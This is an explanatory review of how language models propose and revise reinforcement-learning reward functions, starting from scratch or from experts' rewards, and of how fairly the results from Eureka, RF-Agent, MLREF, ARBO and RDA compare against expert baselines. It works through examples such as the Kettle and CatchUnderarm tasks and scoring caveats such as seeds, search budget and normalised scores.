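# Automated improvement of human-written reward functions: baselines and compute controls

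## What is being improved, and how is success measured?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The formula or code that produces the score is the reward function, and for most tasks an expert writes it by hand. A large language model can now do part of this work by reading a description of the task and some of the simulator's code, then proposing a reward function. A new agent trains on the proposed function, and its performance on a separate measure of success determines whether the proposal is kept.

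Agents produced by an automated search for better reward functions often outperform agents trained on the expert's reward function. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the new reward function, because the search also uses a lot of computing time and picks the best of many attempts. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots and small grid worlds. In many of the studies, a language model writes a reward function from scratch instead of revising the expert's, and the human-written one is only a baseline for comparison.

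### Agents, policies and training runs

The learner, or agent, acts in an environment one time step at a time. At each step it observes the state of the environment and picks an action; the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, in most modern work a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the attempt ends or time runs out. The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting a little less:

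return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually just below 1 (0.99 is common). Because the agent maximises a sum, a small reward it can collect at every step may outweigh a large one it can earn only once.

A training run starts with an untrained policy and improves it over a fixed number of environment steps. Most studies of reward search train with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). This algorithm alternates between gathering experience with the current policy and making a limited change to the policy to favour actions that did better than expected. An algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate, are called hyperparameters. A number called the seed fixes the random elements of a run, and the same reward can produce quite different agents under different seeds.

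In one example task, the Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand simulated in Isaac Gym, has to turn an object to a target orientation. At each step, its policy takes in 211 numbers describing the hand and the object and outputs 20 that drive the joints. When the object reaches the target orientation, the simulator sets a new one.

### The task metric and the reward

The benchmark's designers score this task by counting how many targets in a row the hand reaches. The hand reaches a target when it brings the object within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of that target. A measure like this, used to evaluate the trained agent, is the task metric. Many papers call it the fitness function and write it as F.

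If the metric itself were used as the reward, the agent would receive a sparse reward, given only when the object reaches the target. An untrained hand moves its fingers more or less at random and seldom brings the object there, so nearly every attempt gets the same reward of zero. Booth, Knox and colleagues note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that researchers rarely train on sparse rewards for this reason. Not every metric is sparse. For a simulated humanoid that has to run as fast as possible, the usual metric is the distance gained since the last step, which gives the agent feedback at every step.

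Where the metric is sparse, designers add terms for intermediate progress, and the result is a shaped reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, print one for the hand with three terms. The language model GPT-4 wrote it from scratch, but it has the structure that an expert might choose:

R = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin

- rotation = exp(−30e), where e is the orientation error, 0 when the object matches the target
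- distance = exp(−10d), where d measures how far the fingertips are from the object
- spin = exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) when the object's rotation speed ω exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The hand now gets some reward for touching the object and more for turning it the right way. The constants matter as much as the choice of terms. At an orientation error of 0.1, the rotation term has already fallen to 0.05, so it affects the agent only close to the target. The spin penalty looks like a mistake, because it is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster. At ω = 1 it has lost over nine tenths of its value. Whether this does any harm is hard to tell from the formula, so one has to train a hand with this reward and count the targets it reaches.

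The reward and the metric can also move differently during training. In one run that Ma and colleagues report, an earlier version of the hand's reward consisted of a rotation term alone. The average value of that term reached 0.31 by the second checkpoint and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34. Over the same checkpoints, the number of consecutive successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. This is probably because each success brings a new target, which raises the orientation error again, so a hand that is getting much better at the task shows almost no change in average reward. Comparing two rewards by how much reward their agents collect would therefore be misleading, and the comparison has to use the metric.

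Shaping can also change which behaviour is best, for instance if the hand can collect its distance bonus indefinitely by holding the object still. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, write it as R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and Φ a rating of how promising a state is. The agent gains a bonus for moving to a more promising state and loses it on moving away. The three-term reward above does not have this form.

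### The reward design problem

The separation of metric from reward gives the search for rewards a precise statement, and it predates language models. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took a learning agent, a set of possible reward functions and a fitness function, and defined the optimal reward as the one under which the agent's behaviour achieves the highest expected fitness across the environments of interest. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, later put the same idea in terms of a designer who has one reward function for evaluating behaviour and may build a different one into the agent to guide it. In the compact notation of Ma and colleagues, the problem is:

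choose R to maximise F(A(R))

A is the training algorithm, A(R) is the policy it produces when it trains on R, and F is the task metric. The two versions differ in what counts as a good reward function. Singh and colleagues scored everything the agent did over its lifetime, including early mistakes, so a reward function scored higher if it made the agent learn quickly. In their Eureka system, Ma and colleagues score policies at checkpoints during training and take the best result, so a slow start does not lower a reward function's score.

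The reward function that leads to the best score on a metric need not resemble that metric. Singh and colleagues showed this in a 6 × 6 grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They searched exhaustively through 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, without starting from an expert's reward. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalised thirst, and penalties much larger or smaller than 0.04 did worse. Some rewards made the agent thirsty far less often but still led to low fitness, because it drank when it should have been eating.

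Computing F(A(R)) takes a lot of compute because of the training step, A. The score depends on R only through the policy that training produces, so the designer has to run the training to score a reward. In the grid world, this meant placing a new agent in a sampled environment, running it for 75,000 steps, recording its fitness, averaging over many environments, and repeating all of this for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. Even a small change to a coefficient requires repeating the whole procedure.

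Training agents to test each reward is practical in a small grid world. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards in a version of the same world, training ten agents for each with a simple tabular learning method. When they moved to neural-network methods such as PPO, each agent took between 3 and 11 minutes to train, and they cut the list to 107 rewards. At 3 minutes each, the full set of 51,960 runs would have taken about 108 days for a single algorithm if run one after another. Robot simulation needs much more computation per agent, so Eureka runs many simulations in parallel on graphics processors. It trains one agent for each proposed reward, or candidate. A search covers up to 80 candidates and took under a day on a machine with eight A100 processors. Ma and colleagues repeated the search five times for every task, for a total of up to 400 training runs per task before the final evaluation.

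### Why experts' rewards leave room for improvement

Experts also design reward functions mostly by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. Ma and colleagues cite the survey as finding that 89% of respondents consider their own rewards suboptimal, but this misreads the answers. Respondents reported whether they had seen suboptimal *behaviour* after training, and they could tick several options. Four of the 24 ticked "no", which leaves at most 20 people, or 83%. Counting ticks instead of people gives 31 of 35, or 89%, which is probably where the number comes from. Practitioners also mix their remedies. When an agent's performance stalled, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the learning algorithm or its hyperparameters.

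A survey cannot show how good the resulting rewards are, so Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for the hungry-thirsty world. Each had an hour and could choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and they tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Nearly all (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse one. In 53% of cases the submitted reward failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one placement of food and water, its optimal policy did worse than the optimal policy under the sparse reward. This test is strict, and 83% of the submissions passed when food and water were close together. The participants included 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates, and an engineer who spends months on one robot may well do better.

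The most common mistake, made by 83% of participants, was to rank the four states by desirability and assign values in that order, without working out what the values would add up to over time. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry and −1.0 for being both. The best policy under these values is to stand at the water and drink forever, so the agent collects 0.3 at nearly every step and never eats.

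Rewards in published benchmarks also have weaknesses. In the CatchUnderarm task, two simulated hands pass an object from palm to palm, and the expert's reward is exp(−0.2(50d + θ)), where d is the object's distance from its goal and θ is its orientation error in radians. In a training run that Ma and colleagues report for this reward, the average distance fell from 0.41 to 0.21, while the orientation error barely changed, from 2.21 to 2.20. Because distance has a weight of 50, it contributed about 20 to the sum at the start, while orientation contributed about 2. The task's metric counts only whether d is below 0.03, so the orientation term was not necessary for success. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts generally know which quantities belong in a reward but are less good at combining them. CatchUnderarm fits the second claim better than the first, and a program that can do many training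 runs could try to improve both the choice of quantities and their weights.

### Where a higher score can come from

When a search finds a reward whose agent beats the expert's on the task metric, the difference may come from the random seeds used in training. In one Eureka search on the hand, again starting from scratch, the rotation-only reward scored 9.29 consecutive successes, and a later reward with an added spin penalty scored 10.43, a rise of 12%. The penalty may well have helped the hand to learn, but each score came from a single training run, and another pair of seeds could have narrowed the gap or reversed it.

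Search effort can also raise the score. Eureka draws 16 candidates at a time and carries the highest scorer forward. Even if all 16 were equally good, the highest score would be above average because training is noisy. An expert's reward that goes through one round of training doesn't get this advantage, and an expert with 400 training runs might also have found a better formula.

Comparisons should also account for the length of training. Eureka trains a new agent for each candidate reward, using the benchmark's default training settings. If a procedure instead continues training the same agent under each revised reward, a late success may be due more to the additional training than to the revision.

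The choice of hyperparameters can favor either the new reward or the human-written one. Ma and colleagues kept PPO settings that others had tuned for the human-written rewards, which puts the new rewards at a disadvantage. Singh and colleagues searched over learning and exploration rates for every reward and compared each at its best settings. A study that tuned the settings for its new reward but left the expert's reward on the defaults could report a gain even if the two rewards were equally good.

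## How does the loop revise a human-written reward?

By default, Eureka has GPT-4 write the first reward functions from a task description and the simulator's source code, without the reward code, rather than revise an expert's reward function. With a small change to the first round, the same procedure can start from an expert's reward function. Later systems keep Eureka's outline but change how they store results, choose a reward to revise or judge the trained agent.

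### The Eureka loop

Eureka is a loop that generates reward functions and selects among them. The first prompt contains a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that computes the agent's observations. A script extracts this code, which keeps the prompt short and gives GPT-4 the names of variables such as the object's position. The prompt requires the reward function to use only variables that exist in the environment and to return each of its terms separately along with the total.

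One round, or iteration, has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently from the same prompt.
2. Eureka trains one agent on each function that runs without an error, using a single PPO run with the benchmark's default settings.
3. It scores each agent by the task metric and picks the reward function with the highest score.
4. A script summarises that function's training run in a short text, the training feedback.
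5. GPT-4 receives the winning function, its training feedback and a request for an improved version. Its next 16 answers are the candidates for the next round.

Generating 16 functions at a time also guards against faulty code. If 70% of GPT-4's functions crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. Ma and colleagues got at least one working function in the first round for every environment they tried.

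The training feedback lists the value of every reward term at ten checkpoints, along with the task metric and episode length. From the metric alone, GPT-4 could judge how well the agent did but not which term to change. The prompt then gives three rules for interpreting these numbers. GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training, and rescale any term that is much larger than the others.

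Each Eureka search has five rounds. In each revision, GPT-4 receives only the previous round's winner and its feedback, and builds on that winner even when an earlier reward function scored higher. Eureka stores the best reward function found so far separately and returns it at the end. After five separate searches, or restarts, Ma and colleagues train five new agents on the final reward function and report their average score.

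### Starting from an expert's reward

Ma and colleagues replace the output of Eureka's first round with a reward function written by a human expert. Eureka trains an agent on this function, generates the training feedback, and sends the function and feedback to GPT-4. Later rounds run as usual. Because the first round trains one agent instead of 16, a five-round search covers up to 65 candidates instead of 80.

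Ma and colleagues first rewrite the expert's code to return its reward terms separately and remove variables the reward does not need. Their example of a cluttered human reward comes from PushBlock, a task in which two hands push two blocks to their targets. The function takes 39 inputs, but the reward depends on only 14 of them. It also computes a penalty for large actions but never adds it to the total. Several older formulas remain in the code as comments, which Ma and colleagues read as traces of trial and error. The cleaned-up rewards they print for two other tasks have no such comments, so GPT-4 gets no record of what the expert had already tried.

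Starting from the expert's reward also ensures that the search never returns a function that scored lower than the expert's during the search. Eureka replaces its stored best only when a candidate scores higher, so if every revision fails, it returns the expert's function. The returned function can still score lower than the expert's when Ma and colleagues train new agents for the final evaluation. They report that Eureka started this way beat both the expert's reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they selected for the test. The replacement rule makes the improvement over the expert's reward less surprising.

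The expert's formula also drops out of the prompt quickly. Once a revision wins a round, GPT-4 sees that revision and its feedback instead, and no longer sees any parts of the original that the revision left out.

### A worked revision: the kettle

In the Kettle task, one simulated hand has to hold a kettle and the other a bucket, and together they have to pour. The metric counts a success when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. After the clean-up, the expert's reward is:

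R = 1 + pour − right − left

- right = the summed distance from the five right fingertips to the kettle's handle
- left = the summed distance from the five left fingertips to the bucket's handle
- pour = 0.5 − 2D when both sums are below 0.7, and 0 otherwise, where D is the distance from the spout to the bucket's handle

According to Ma and colleagues' training feedback, the agent learned to reach for the handles but not to pour. The right-hand sum fell from 0.93 to 0.34 by the second checkpoint and then stayed near 0.4. The left-hand sum started at 1.47, ended at 0.85, and averaged above 0.7 at nine of the ten checkpoints, so the pouring term was probably switched off much of the time. That term averaged between −0.02 and 0.04, and the success rate was 0.00 at every checkpoint.

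Another weakness of the formula is that the pouring term is negative whenever D is above 0.25. An agent that grasps both handles while the spout is still far from the bucket therefore loses reward when the term switches on.

GPT-4 kept all three terms, although the prompt's rule for near-zero success calls for a complete rewrite. Its revision was:

R = 5 × pour − 3 × right − 2 × left

- pour = 1 − 2D, under the same condition as before
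- right = 1 − exp(−0.1 × the right-hand sum)
- left = 1 − exp(−0.1 × the left-hand sum)

The pouring term is now positive up to D = 0.5, which makes the agent less likely to lose reward for a good grasp. Moving the spout 0.1 closer to the bucket earns 1.0, compared with 0.2 under the expert's reward. Over most of the distances in this run, the exponentials are close to straight lines, with slopes of about 0.3 for the right hand and 0.2 for the left, compared with 1 for both in the expert's reward. Per unit of distance, the spout counts 33 to 50 times as much as either hand, up from twice as much. GPT-4's explanation included the small pouring term and the lack of success, but not the penalty for grasping too early.

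Ma and colleagues list success rates of 0.11 for the expert's reward and 0.91 for Eureka's. The revision they print is the best of its round, so a typical one was probably worse. The feedback also came from a poor run for the expert's reward, in which the success rate peaked at 0.01.

### Coefficients, functional forms and new terms

A revision can change a coefficient, change the functional form of a term, add a term or remove one. Ma and colleagues illustrate the first three with the Shadow Hand reward, which GPT-4 wrote from scratch. GPT-4 changed a coefficient in the rotation term, from exp(−20e) to exp(−30e), where e is the orientation error. It also changed the form of the distance term. The earlier version added the raw distance d between fingertips and object to the total, so the hand earned more by staying away from the object. With the new form, exp(−10d), it earns more by coming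 closer. GPT-4 also added a spin penalty. In a search on the simulated humanoid, it removed a term that had been zero throughout training.

The code alone can be misleading about which kind of edit took place. In CatchUnderarm, the orientation error had hardly moved while the agent trained on the expert's reward. GPT-4 announced that it would make the reward more sensitive to orientation and leave the distance part as it was. It then wrote a product of two exponentials with a new named constant, which looks like a change of form. Multiplied out, with d for the object's distance from its goal and θ for its orientation error, the two versions are:

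before: exp(−10d − 0.2θ)

after: exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ)

The edit changes only the reward's coefficients. It halves the weight on orientation and raises the weight on distance by a quarter. GPT-4's explanation of the edit matches neither change, so it would mislead a reader who relied on it. The edit may still have helped, because the task metric ignores orientation and the listed success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.64.

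The kind of edit affects how much credit the language model deserves. A simple numerical search over two constants could have found the new CatchUnderarm reward without a language model, but it could not have added a spin penalty to a formula that had no spin term.

Many revisions combine several kinds of change. In one humanoid search, which also started from scratch, GPT-4 rescaled the speed and posture terms and added an energy penalty. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37, but because GPT-4 made all three changes at once, there is no way to tell which of them helped.

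### What later systems change

Eureka can lose useful changes to the reward because it keeps only a short history of its revisions. Ma and colleagues also tried a version in which a person watches the humanoid run and types the feedback. When the humanoid moved in a low waddle, GPT-4 added a penalty for keeping the torso low. The next revision dropped the penalty, and the person had to ask for it again.

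A search can keep more results without using them. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, examined logs from a search that stored its candidates in a tree. The search ran on seven tasks from Bi-DexHands, the two-handed benchmark that includes Kettle and CatchUnderarm. Of 684 candidates, 77% neither improved on the best score so far nor appeared in a later prompt.

#### Tree search: RF-Agent

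Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange the candidates in a tree, where each reward function is a node and its revisions are the branches below it. Their system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that divides effort between promising branches and neglected ones. Starting at the root, it moves repeatedly to the child with the highest value of:

value + λ × (√(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + self-check)

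The value reflects the task scores of the node and its descendants, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N counts how often the search has visited a node. The self-check is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level agent. It is meant for hard tasks, where early candidates all score close to zero and the metric cannot rank them. The weight λ shrinks during the search.

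Suppose a parent has 11 visits, ten to a child with value 0.9 and one to a child with value 0.5. With λ at 0.4, and leaving out the self-check, the children score 1.18 and 1.39, so the search picks the weaker but less explored child. With λ at 0.1, they score 0.97 and 0.72, so the search picks the stronger child. Eureka has no equivalent of the first choice because it always revises the latest winner.

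RF-Agent then asks the language model for five types of revision. One changes the structure of the reward, and another changes only its weights. A third combines the reward with parts of other high-scoring rewards. A fourth takes into account the revisions that led to the current node, and the last creates a structure unlike those already in the tree. Asking for structure and weight changes separately makes it easier to see which kind of edit produced a gain, although the model may not follow the request exactly.

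#### Reusable terms: MLREF

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to solve problems like the lost torso penalty. It keeps a pool of separate reward terms, called modules, and builds each reward function as a weighted sum of modules from the pool. In each round, the language model produces several versions of the pool. It may add or delete a module, change a module's code, or replace both the code and the written description of the module's purpose.

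After training, MLREF discards every version that scored more than a set margin below the best past result. It then merges the modules of the remaining versions, keeping the one from the better version when two share a name. If no version passes, the system gives the failed attempts to the language model as feedback and goes back to the previous pool, so a single bad round cannot remove a module that worked.

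The weights come from the language model's judgement of each module and from the correlation between the module's value and the task metric during training. The correlation needs no extra training runs, but it is weak evidence that a module helps. A module's value can rise with the metric simply because the agent is getting better at the task. Removing the module and training again would be a more direct test.

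#### An agent that plans the search: ARBO

Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF use fixed rules to choose which past results go into a prompt. In ARBO, Li and colleagues let the language model choose, running it as an agent with command-line tools. The agent can open the full log of past candidates, plot or compare their training curves, and read the error messages of those that crashed. It can then write as many new candidates as it thinks useful, up to a cap. It also keeps a file of notes with its diagnoses and plans for the next round.

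A separate program trains and scores the candidates, and the agent cannot run that program or change its log. A fixed schedule determines when the agent refines the current best reward and when it starts afresh, because a language model choosing for itself may keep refining one reward. The schedule starts with five rounds of new designs and then switches to refinement. After 20 refinement rounds in a row without an improvement, it allows up to five more rounds of new designs.

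Reading the log takes many tokens. On the Bi-DexHands tasks, ARBO took in about 177,000 tokens of text per candidate, compared with about 3,900 for Eureka. Li and colleagues gave both the same number of candidates and argue that policy training uses most of the compute, but the two searches did not have equal language-model budgets.

#### Feedback from video: RDA

Numerical feedback may not show how an agent achieves its score. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a humanoid had to push a package gently to a target. An agent trained on a Eureka reward threw the package there instead, and the success rate does not distinguish throwing from pushing.

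The RDA system uses a model that can interpret video as well as text. The model first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package and standing behind it. After each training run, it uses recordings of the agent to score every subtask between 0 and 1 and describe what went wrong. The next revision of the reward is based on these descriptions, and the model may also rewrite subtasks that turned out to be vague.

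RDA also selects the reward with the highest average subtask score, whereas Eureka selects the one with the highest task metric. These criteria can favour different rewards, and errors by the video model can affect RDA's choice. To save computation, RDA may also use a warm start, continuing to train the previous round's best agent under the new reward.

Other designs divide the work among several agents. Lee and colleagues cite one, Prompt-to-Policy (Chung et al., 2026), in which specialised agents run the reward-engineering loop and a vision-language model judges the resulting behaviour.

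### Which systems can take an expert's reward?

Eureka has an explicit procedure for starting from an expert's reward. RF-Agent, MLREF, ARBO and RDA, as their developers describe them, start from rewards that a model writes from scratch. All four could probably be adapted to start from a human-written one, some more easily than others.

ARBO would need the least work to start from an expert's reward. Li and colleagues start with an empty log, but the expert's reward could be its first entry, with a score and training curves like any other candidate. The schedule would have to skip its opening rounds of new designs, or the agent would begin by moving away from the expert's formula. In RF-Agent, the expert's reward could be placed directly below the root of the tree. Each node also stores a short explanation of the design, which the expert or the language model would have to write.

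MLREF is harder to apply because it requires the reward to be a weighted sum of modules. The Kettle reward splits easily into three modules, one for each hand and one for pouring. The CatchUnderarm reward would have to enter the pool as a single module because it is the exponential of a sum, so MLREF could not credit distance and orientation separately. MLREF would also replace the expert's weights with its own unless someone changed that step.

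Lee and colleagues use the benchmarks' human-written rewards only as baselines. RDA builds each reward from terms that match its subtasks, and an expert's terms may not match those subtasks. Even if RDA started from an expert's reward, it would judge revisions by its video scores, so a revision could replace that reward without raising the task metric.

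## How much do refined rewards raise task success?

On most benchmark tasks, agents score higher when trained on a reward found by automated search than on one written by an expert. Some tasks show no clear difference, while on others the success rate rises from about 10% to about 90%. In most of these results, a language model wrote the reward from scratch, but Eureka also tests starting the search from an expert's reward.

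### Results when the search starts from the expert's reward

Ma and colleagues ran this test on several two-handed tasks from Bi-DexHands, chosen to vary in how well ordinary Eureka, which starts from scratch, had done relative to the expert's reward. On every task they tested, starting Eureka from the expert's reward scored higher than either the unchanged reward or ordinary Eureka, whether the expert's reward was good or poor.

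Eureka's replacement rule made the win over the expert likely, so the win over ordinary Eureka is more informative. Ordinary Eureka, which searched from scratch, had a larger budget of up to 80 candidates instead of 65. The expert's formula therefore seems to have provided something that GPT-4 did not find by itself. This could be a useful term or coefficient, or working code to build on. Working code could help on a hard task, where all 16 rewards in the first round may score close to zero and the training feedback then offers GPT-4 little guidance. In either case, someone who already has an expert's reward would do well to start from it.

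The revisions raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91 on Kettle and from 0.33 to 0.64 on CatchUnderarm. Ma and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so a typical gain may be smaller. The experiment also used a March 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model might find on its own what GPT-4 took from the expert, which would make starting from the expert's reward function less valuable.

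### Do experts choose the right variables but combine them poorly?

In both the Kettle and CatchUnderarm revisions, GPT-4 kept the expert's variables and changed only their weights and the shapes of the terms. This fits Ma and colleagues' explanation that experts know which variables matter but combine them poorly.

A comparison with an older system, L2R (Language to Rewards), also bears on the explanation. L2R has a language model build a reward by choosing from a fixed menu of terms. Ma and colleagues made the menu from the terms of the experts' rewards where they could, and L2R added up the chosen terms with equal weights. It did about as well as the newer system on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but far worse on tasks with many joints. One L2R reward for the Kettle task had a success rate of 0.07, below the expert reward's 0.11. Access to an expert's terms is therefore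 not enough to produce a good reward, though the language model's poor choice of terms may also have contributed to the low scores.

Ma and colleagues also measured how closely Eureka's rewards followed the experts' on the Isaac Gym tasks. They computed both rewards for each step an agent went through in training, then calculated the correlation between them. Most correlations were weak, a few were negative, and they tended to be lower on harder tasks. Eureka was therefore not just rewriting the experts' formulas in different code. But a weak correlation doesn't show that the two rewards use different variables. If distance and orientation vary independently, a reward that depends mostly on distance will have almost no correlation with one that depends mostly on orientation, even if both formulas contain both variables.

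A cleaner test would run two searches from the same expert-written reward. The first would change only the coefficients and shapes of existing terms, while the second could also add variables. If Ma and colleagues are right, the first search should achieve most of the second's gain.

### Eureka's results on 29 tasks

In the main Eureka experiment, GPT-4 wrote rewards from scratch for 29 tasks. Nine came from Isaac Gym and included running, hovering and opening a cabinet. The other 20 were the two-handed tasks in Bi-DexHands. Each score is an average over five newly trained agents, and Eureka's reward was the best from five restarts.

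The Eureka paper's headline result is that Eureka outperformed the expert's reward on 83% of the tasks. According to the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the expert's reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed Bi-DexHands tasks. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure appears to count ties as wins. The expert's reward did better on the other five Bi-DexHands tasks.

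Eureka's advantage also held in another simulator, MuJoCo, where a humanoid trained with its reward ran at a speed of 7.68, 30% faster than the 5.92 reached with the official human-written reward. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, scores fell, but Eureka still matched or beat the expert-written rewards on most of the Isaac Gym tasks.

In another demonstration, Eureka's reward helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen through repeated cycles, a task that Ma and colleagues say manual reward design could not previously solve. However, they compared only agents trained with a Eureka reward in different ways, so the results provide no estimate of the improvement over an expert's reward.

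### The human-normalised score

Tasks measure success in different units, such as speed, distance or the share of successful attempts. To average across them, Ma and colleagues use a human-normalised score:

normalised score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Each term is the task-metric score of agents trained on the corresponding reward. A method that matches the sparse reward scores 0, and one that matches the expert's reward scores 1 if the expert's reward beats the sparse one. If the expert's reward does worse, it scores −1, and a method's distance from 1 no longer measures its improvement over the expert.

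Eureka's average improvement of 52% corresponds to a mean normalised score of 1.52, not to a 52% higher success rate. If the sparse reward gave a success rate of 0.50 and the expert's reward gave 0.60, a normalised score of 1.52 would correspond to a success rate of 0.652, only about 9% above the expert's.

Two results from Gao and colleagues, who developed RF-Agent, show how much the score depends on the baselines. In FrankaCabinet, a robot arm has to open a cabinet. The success rate was 0.04 with the sparse reward, 0.11 with the expert's and 0.79 with a reward that RF-Agent wrote from scratch:

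(0.79 − 0.04) / (0.11 − 0.04) = 10.7

In Anymal, a four-legged robot has to move at a set velocity, and the metric is the negative of its error. The scores were −2.05, −0.03 and −0.01:

(−0.01 + 2.05) / (−0.03 + 2.05) = 1.01

RF-Agent removed two thirds of the error left by the expert's reward, but its normalised score is almost the same as the expert's. The cabinet score is ten times higher because the expert's reward was hardly better than the sparse one. The cabinet score is also unreliable, because the standard deviations of the expert's and the sparse results (0.07 and 0.08) were about as large as the gap between the two averages. If the expert's average had been 0.18 instead of 0.11, the same RF-Agent result would have scored 5.4.

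Ma and colleagues also had extreme scores, so they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before calculating the 52% average. The upper limit would turn the cabinet's 10.7 into 3, which lowers the mean. The lower limit raises it, because a reward that does worse than the sparse one counts as 0 instead of a negative number. Even with these limits, the average could come from a small gain on most tasks and a very large gain on a few. For example, if seven of the 29 tasks scored 3, the other 22 would need to average only about 1.05 for the mean to be 1.52.

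### RF-Agent against experts and Eureka

Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent's rewards with the experts' on seven Isaac Gym tasks. They trained five agents with different seeds on each final reward. Each search started from scratch and covered 80 candidates, using either GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In the table, higher scores are better for every task.

| Task | Sparse | Expert | Eureka, GPT-4o-mini | RF-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka, GPT-4o | RF-Agent, GPT-4o |
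|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running) | 0.14 | 6.75 | 4.87 | 6.22 | 5.77 | 7.10 |
| Anymal (set velocity) | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.67 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Humanoid (running) | 3.01 | 5.89 | 3.29 | 5.91 | 5.44 | 6.37 |
| Quadcopter (hovering) | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| AllegroHand (turning an object) | 0.03 | 11.41 | 13.87 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 24.04 |
| FrankaCabinet (opening a cabinet) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
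| ShadowHand (turning an object) | 0.04 | 8.56 | 10.81 | 13.13 | 12.27 | 14.09 |

The expert's reward beat Eureka on Ant and Humanoid with both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. With GPT-4o-mini, Eureka also lost on Anymal and FrankaCabinet, and its mean normalised score was 0.63, compared with 1 for the expert. With GPT-4o, the mean rose to 2.00, so whether a search beats the expert can depend on the language model. Revolve, a search that combines and modifies rewards from a stored population, also lost to the expert on Ant and Humanoid with both models.

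These results are less favourable to Eureka than those of Ma and colleagues, who found that it at least matched the expert on every Isaac Gym task. Ma and colleagues used a different language model and chose the best reward from five searches of up to 80 candidates each, whereas Gao and colleagues allowed 80 candidates in total.

RF-Agent did better. With GPT-4o-mini it scored below the expert's reward only on Ant, and with GPT-4o it had the higher average on all seven tasks. Its lead on Humanoid was small (6.37 to 5.89) and could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviation of the five expert runs was 0.81. Its leads were much larger on the two hand tasks, where its average number of consecutive successes was about twice the expert's on AllegroHand and about 65% higher on ShadowHand.

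RF-Agent with GPT-4o had a mean normalised score of 2.68, but more than half of the total came from the cabinet task. Limiting each task's score to between 0 and 3 reduces the mean to 1.58. The median task scored 1.17.

Gao and colleagues also tested ten Bi-DexHands tasks, this time with up to 512 candidates and GPT-4o-mini. They divided the tasks into two groups by the success rate of the expert's reward. In the high-success group, Eureka and Revolve reached less than half the expert's success rate on tasks such as placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the expert. All the automated methods performed well in the group where the expert's reward did poorly.

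The search seems to help most where the expert's reward is weak, which makes sense because a strong reward leaves less room for improvement. But the way Gao and colleagues grouped the tasks probably exaggerates this pattern. An unlucky set of training runs lowers the expert's score, which can move a task into the weak group and also makes the search look better by comparison.

### MLREF and the effect of one task

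Liu and colleagues tested MLREF on the same seven Isaac Gym tasks and ten from Bi-DexHands, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model and five seeds for the final evaluation. They included expert scores only for the Isaac Gym tasks and took these from Gao and colleagues instead of training new agents on the experts' rewards.

MLREF's average was higher than the expert's on all seven tasks. It scored 12.47 against 6.75 on Ant, and 7.40 against 5.89 on Humanoid. It scored 11.75 against 8.56 on ShadowHand, but the standard deviation was 9.69, so at least one of the five agents must have scored below the expert's average.

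The difference on Ant may come more from training than from the reward. Liu and colleagues trained their final agents for 20,000 epochs (rounds of collecting experience and updating the policy), but the expert scores come from agents that were not trained at that setting. In their study, Eureka reached 12.35 on Ant, more than twice its best score in the RF-Agent study. The newer language model may explain part of this, but MLREF still scored 10.77 with GPT-4o in its place. Even with the longer training, RF-Agent's rewards scored below the expert's on two tasks, Humanoid (5.56 against 5.89) and Quadcopter (−0.277 against −0.08).

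Liu and colleagues report that MLREF outperforms the best other automated method by 25.2% on "locomotion". They use this label for all seven Isaac Gym tasks, including the cabinet and the two hand tasks. The cabinet accounts for the entire lead, as one can see by recalculating the mean normalised scores from their results:

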